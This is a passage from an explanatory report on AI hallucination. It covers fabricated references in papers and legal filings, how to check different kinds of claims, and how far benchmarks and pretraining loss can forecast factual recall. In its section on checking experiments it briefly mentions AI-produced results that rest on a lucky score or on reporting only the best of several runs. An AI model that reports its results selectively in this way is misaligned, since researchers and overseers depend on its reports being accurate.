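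Newer models still have this problem in ordinary research work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October test of six models on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. They concluded that AI could not yet automate the work. Epoch AI later tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. These tasks come from one organisation and test much besides factual accuracy.

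### Invented references in papers and court filings

An invented reference is among the easiest factual errors to count, because a search of library catalogues can show that no such work exists. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who examined about 125.6 million references in 2.5 million biomedical papers. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. That is only about one reference in 31,000, but the problem is growing quickly:

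| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| Early 2026 | 1 in 277 |

A second large study estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared across three preprint servers and PubMed Central in 2025. The two totals are not comparable because Topaz and colleagues counted individual fabrications in biomedical papers, while the second study estimated a total for a wider range of subjects.

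Computer scientists have the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found at least one invented reference in nearly 300 of them. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of one leading conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

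The usual safeguards were not designed to catch errors such as fabricated references. Moderators at arXiv, the largest preprint server in computing and physics, screen submissions but do not systematically check reference lists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 78.8% of non-existent references in submissions pass this screening. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tells reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but doesn't require them to verify every line.

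*LLM hallucinations in the wild* also found that, in papers with some invented references, the genuine ones favour productive and influential authors more than the references in similar papers with no invented ones. We would expect this if researchers had taken many references from a model's memory, because models recall popular topics better than obscure ones. A reference list can therefore give a distorted picture of a field even if every reference is real.

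Courts have also found many invented legal authorities. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had made up. Not all of the cases involved invented law; in another, a police officer used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement.

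*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), listed 100 confirmed or suspected UK cases by October. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. Both lists include only cases in which someone noticed a problem, so they give no error rate. They could also grow because judges and opponents check more closely, even if lawyers make no more mistakes.

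Citations to real cases can also mislead a court. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which a lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations. The lawyer then filed a corrected brief that no longer put invented words in quotation marks but still described the cited cases inaccurately.

### Matching checks to claims

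The most useful check depends on the claim, and each leaves something uncovered:

| Claim | Suitable check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem is true | Several proof checkers, and an expert who reads the formal statement | Missing credit, wrong history |
| An experiment gave this result | A fresh run by someone else | Badly chosen data |
| A calculation gives this value | Repeating it with premises looked up separately | An unsuitable formula |
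| A source supports this statement | Finding the relevant passage in the source | Errors in the source |
| The work is original and answers the question | Review by specialists | Work the specialists don't know |

The evidence is strongest for formal proofs, because the check covers every step and other people can repeat it. The Yang–Mills case shows why an expert still has to read the theorem. Douglas and colleagues focused on comparing the theorem's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and let the computer check the proof.

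For experiments, Fujimura had a model from a different developer rerun each study from its records before the agent revised the paper. This can catch results that the records do not support. The rerun also needs new random starting values to catch a score that came from repeated attempts, because an exact repeat would reproduce the lucky score. Researchers can avoid the temptation to report only the best score by fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting all of them.

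Software can narrow down which references need attention, but a person should confirm the result before accusing anyone of fabrication. In *Testing Our Foundations*, conservative checking by hand confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented. Checking whether a real source supports a claim is harder to automate, and HalluHard's checker was less accurate at it.

Spot checks can easily miss errors. If two of a report's 40 facts are wrong and a reader checks ten at random, they have only a 44% chance of finding at least one error. It is better to start with the facts that would change the conclusion if they were wrong, and check each against a source that doesn't depend on the model.

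Judgement is still the hardest thing to check without a lot of work. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the human verdicts agreed. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Testing whether AI reviewers can recognise good research would require giving them good papers too.

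## What reasoning benchmarks can and cannot forecast

Forecasters usually predict AI models' future abilities by extending trends in test scores, and most of these tests measure reasoning, coding or a mixture of skills. If recall and reasoning improve at different rates, such a forecast could be right about mathematics but wrong about a job that depends on knowing the correct drug dose or legal precedent.

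### How scores become forecasts

The simplest way to forecast progress is to plot the best score on one test over time and extend the line. How much the forecast reflects factual recall depends on the test. Competition mathematics requires very little recall, GPQA Diamond requires a good deal, and SimpleQA Verified tests almost nothing else. The line can't continue for long, because scores can't exceed 100%.

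*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) avoids this limit by joining many tests into one scale, and Epoch AI uses its method for the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The method estimates how hard each test is by comparing models that took several of the same tests. Epoch AI also fits an S-shaped curve to each test, which in its simplest form is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* sets how steep the curve is. If *a* is 0.2, a model 10 points above a test's difficulty scores 88%. Ten more points of capability take it to 98%, and the next ten add less than 2 percentage points. A harder test would still show those last gains clearly.

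According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now draws on 59 tests and covers 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the tests itself, and only one of those, SimpleQA Verified, is a closed-book fact test. Recall therefore affects the index, but a model could probably gain many points without improving its recall.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, records how long people take to complete tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's 50% time horizon. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers, puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes of human working time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart. At that rate,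 4 hours and 50 minutes would become almost 39 hours within a year.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their lengths. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

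METR's work has focused on software engineering, where a model needs to know programming languages and libraries but probably few arbitrary facts. The horizon also doesn't distinguish a failure caused by a misremembered fact from one caused by a bad plan.

### Do reasoning scores overstate readiness?

One position is that high reasoning scores make models look readier than they are for work that depends on reliable facts. Suppose a task needs one obscure fact and one piece of reasoning, and a model's chances of getting each right are independent. Its chance of completing the task is then the product of the two:

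| | Gets the fact right 50% of the time | Gets the fact right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons correctly 80% of the time | 40% | 76% |
| Reasons correctly 95% of the time | 48% | 90% |

Better reasoning adds only 8 points if the model often gets the fact wrong. A search engine that raises the chance of getting the fact right to 95% adds about 40 points. Someone who tracked only reasoning would expect too much of the model without search and fail to predict most of the improvement from adding search.

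There is good evidence that benchmark trends overstate how well models do real work, although this evidence isn't specifically about factual recall. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from ECI scores with horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Missing knowledge may not explain much of this gap, because real work is also messier than test tasks.

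Reasoning scores overstate readiness for much real work, and METR's results also suggest causes other than unreliable recall. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These look like failures of judgement, as in the research experiments by Kirgis and colleagues.

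### Do saturated tests understate progress?

Models keep learning obscure facts as they get larger, but reasoning tests don't measure this. Li warns that when leading models approach full marks on those tests, people may wrongly conclude that larger models no longer bring much benefit.

His example is Hackergame, an annual hacking contest run by a Linux user group at his university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could identify the contest but gave made-up names for its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real titles from the 2023 contest. By April 2026, three leading models could name challenges from several years. A mathematics test would not have measured this improvement in recall.

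This is only an anecdote, and the later models may have had more web pages about the contest to learn from. Li's larger test is better evidence. In it, recall of rare facts rose with model size but, unlike the abilities the Densing Law covers, hardly improved in newer models of the same size. Forecasting recall therefore depends largely on forecasting model size, which developers often keep secret. If they stopped making models bigger, reasoning scores could keep rising while recall levelled off.

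Replacing a saturated reasoning test with a harder one would not solve the problem, because the new test would still leave out obscure facts. This omission matters a great deal for a model working offline, and less for one that can look up a fact, such as the name of a hacking challenge, in a few seconds.

### The evidence for one general factor

Others argue that separate forecasts are mostly unnecessary because scores on different tests rise together. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues published an influential statistical version of this idea, which describes the scores of many language models in terms of a few underlying capabilities.

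Epoch AI has measured how similarly different tests rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs of tests was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of all the test scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. In Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive, so a model that scored high on it tended to do well on all the tests.

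The second component was barely distinguishable from chance. It gave positive weight to tests of working as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to visual tests and the hardest mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, which explains the title. The remaining components were no larger than those found in random data.

This is strong evidence that scores in mathematics, coding and puzzles rise together, but not much evidence about factual recall. Twelve tests accounted for 80% of the first component's weight, and none was a closed-book fact test. The method can also identify an ability as a separate component only if several tests measure it. With only one recall test among dozens, differences in recall would look much like noise. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores from the five most similar results, which may have made the data look simpler than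 they are.

A single factor may also explain less of the variation in test scores than it once did. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 tests. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77% on one set of tests and from 92% to 64% on another. These shares aren't comparable with Epoch AI's figure of one half, because the share depends heavily on the choice and number of tests.

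Current models can also differ in ways that a single score doesn't show. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the full index in 2026, but Lee found that it scored lower, 164 to 167, on a separate version for software engineering. Epoch AI's *Overview* also mentions a version for mathematics, but none for factual recall.

### Why a correlation does not settle the matter

Two abilities can rise together without either helping the other. Suppose a model's reasoning score is G + u and its recall score is G + v. G is the effect of the developer's overall effort, meaning the size of the model, the amount of data and the amount of training. The other two terms, u and v, are independent influences on each ability. If they vary equally, the correlation between the two scores is:

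correlation = Var(G) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(u))

If the variance of G is 3 and that of u is 1, the correlation is 0.75, close to Epoch AI's median. Among models from the same year with similar budgets, the variance of G might be only 0.5, which would lower the correlation to 0.33. A correlation of 0.75 across all models would therefore be little help in choosing between two current competing models.

Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations. METR's results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

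Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only improve everything at once. In the "contingent" one, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers fund the work. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both. Epoch AI takes the second component of the scores as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

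Reasoning benchmarks can overestimate factual recall when a developer trains a small model hard on reasoning, because the extra training doesn't add the parameters needed to store more facts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b may be an example, since a forecast of its AA-Omniscience result based on its general score would have been much too optimistic.

### What falling pretraining loss shows

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of progress that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI's advances mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore proposes tracking pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

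loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. If a model gives "chocolate" a probability of 50% after the first three words, that token contributes 0.69 to the sum. At 10%, it contributes 2.3.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on unpublished code from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability of the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

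The faster rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the faster rate reflects a period of catching up, and forecasts that extend it would be too high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used little test data.

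Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart. GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly equal losses, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

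Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this omission from 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point yearly gain of the best open models.

In 2026 the mismatch went the other way, with the trend in loss breaking sharply while ECI and METR's own index stayed on trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

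A faster fall in loss could mean that OpenAI's models are storing facts faster. That would be likely if the gain came from larger models, or from training text that covers more facts or repeats them more often. But even loss on ordinary text is a poor measure of stored facts. Suppose one token in a thousand is a birthday that the model can't guess. Each adds ln 365, or about 5.9, to the total loss, so learning them all would lower the average loss by only 0.006. This enormous gain in recall would lower the loss by as much as about two weeks of progress at the 2026 rate.

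Code makes the problem worse. A company's codebase contains few birthdays or founding years, and a model can get better at predicting code by learning programming patterns or making better use of names from earlier in a file. Ivanov found that losses on code and on web text correlate strongly across models, so OpenAI's figures may well reflect wider progress in prediction. But that correlation has the same weakness as the one between benchmarks, and the birthday example applies to web text too.

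In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and public datasets of different years from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If data also explains OpenAI's recent gains, the effect on recall depends on what data the company added. More code, for example, would lower this loss without teaching the model many facts about people or places. OpenAI could show how recall changed by publishing closed-book scores for the same 13 models.

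### A procedure for forecasters

These problems suggest a procedure for forecasting whether models will be able to do a particular kind of work:

1. State which ability the task needs, and how often the model must succeed. Writing code that must pass tests is mainly reasoning, while naming the leading cases on a point of law is mainly recall.
2. Track accuracy on facts, abstention and reasoning as separate trends. A combined score can rise because of any one of them.
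3. Note whether the model may search. If it may, use tests with search, including tests of whether sources support its claims.
4. When developers adopt a new training method, check each trend again and revise only those that have changed.

Progress sped up on some measures, but not all, around the time reasoning models arrived. The best ECI scores rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October of that year (Epoch AI). Of the four measures Epoch AI examined, the one based on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

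Progress can also speed up at different times for different companies. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, perhaps when each company began large-scale training for reasoning. An industry-wide trend would hide this difference, so a forecast about one company's models should also use that company's own results.

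### Is hallucination permanent?

The claim that hallucination is permanent could mean several things. Models will almost certainly always lack some facts, but a model can abstain instead of stating falsehoods about them. It is more useful to forecast whether general-purpose models will keep making false statements often enough to matter.

Reasoning scores can't show whether factual reliability will improve, so the relevant trends are accuracy and abstention. On AA-Omniscience, which allows no search, the leading models' accuracy rose and their error shares fell within a year. Artificial Analysis also compared net scores on the published and unpublished questions in version 1.1. The two scores differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models, so memorised test questions probably don't explain the improvement.

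Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate of 4% shows that high rates are avoidable, but Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model, still guesses often. When models can use search, a forecaster needs to track a different measure, such as HalluHard's share of unsupported claims, and one round of results can't show how fast that share is changing.

Instead of calling a high error rate permanent, a forecaster could make a prediction that someone can check. A model with Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% and Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% would answer about 3.5% of the AA-Omniscience questions wrongly. If a model reaches that level by the end of 2027, the case for a high permanent error rate will be weaker still. If several generations of models trained to abstain never get below Carbon's error share of 5% without giving up correct answers, the error rate may have a floor, perhaps because models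 learned some falsehoods thoroughly and state them with confidence.
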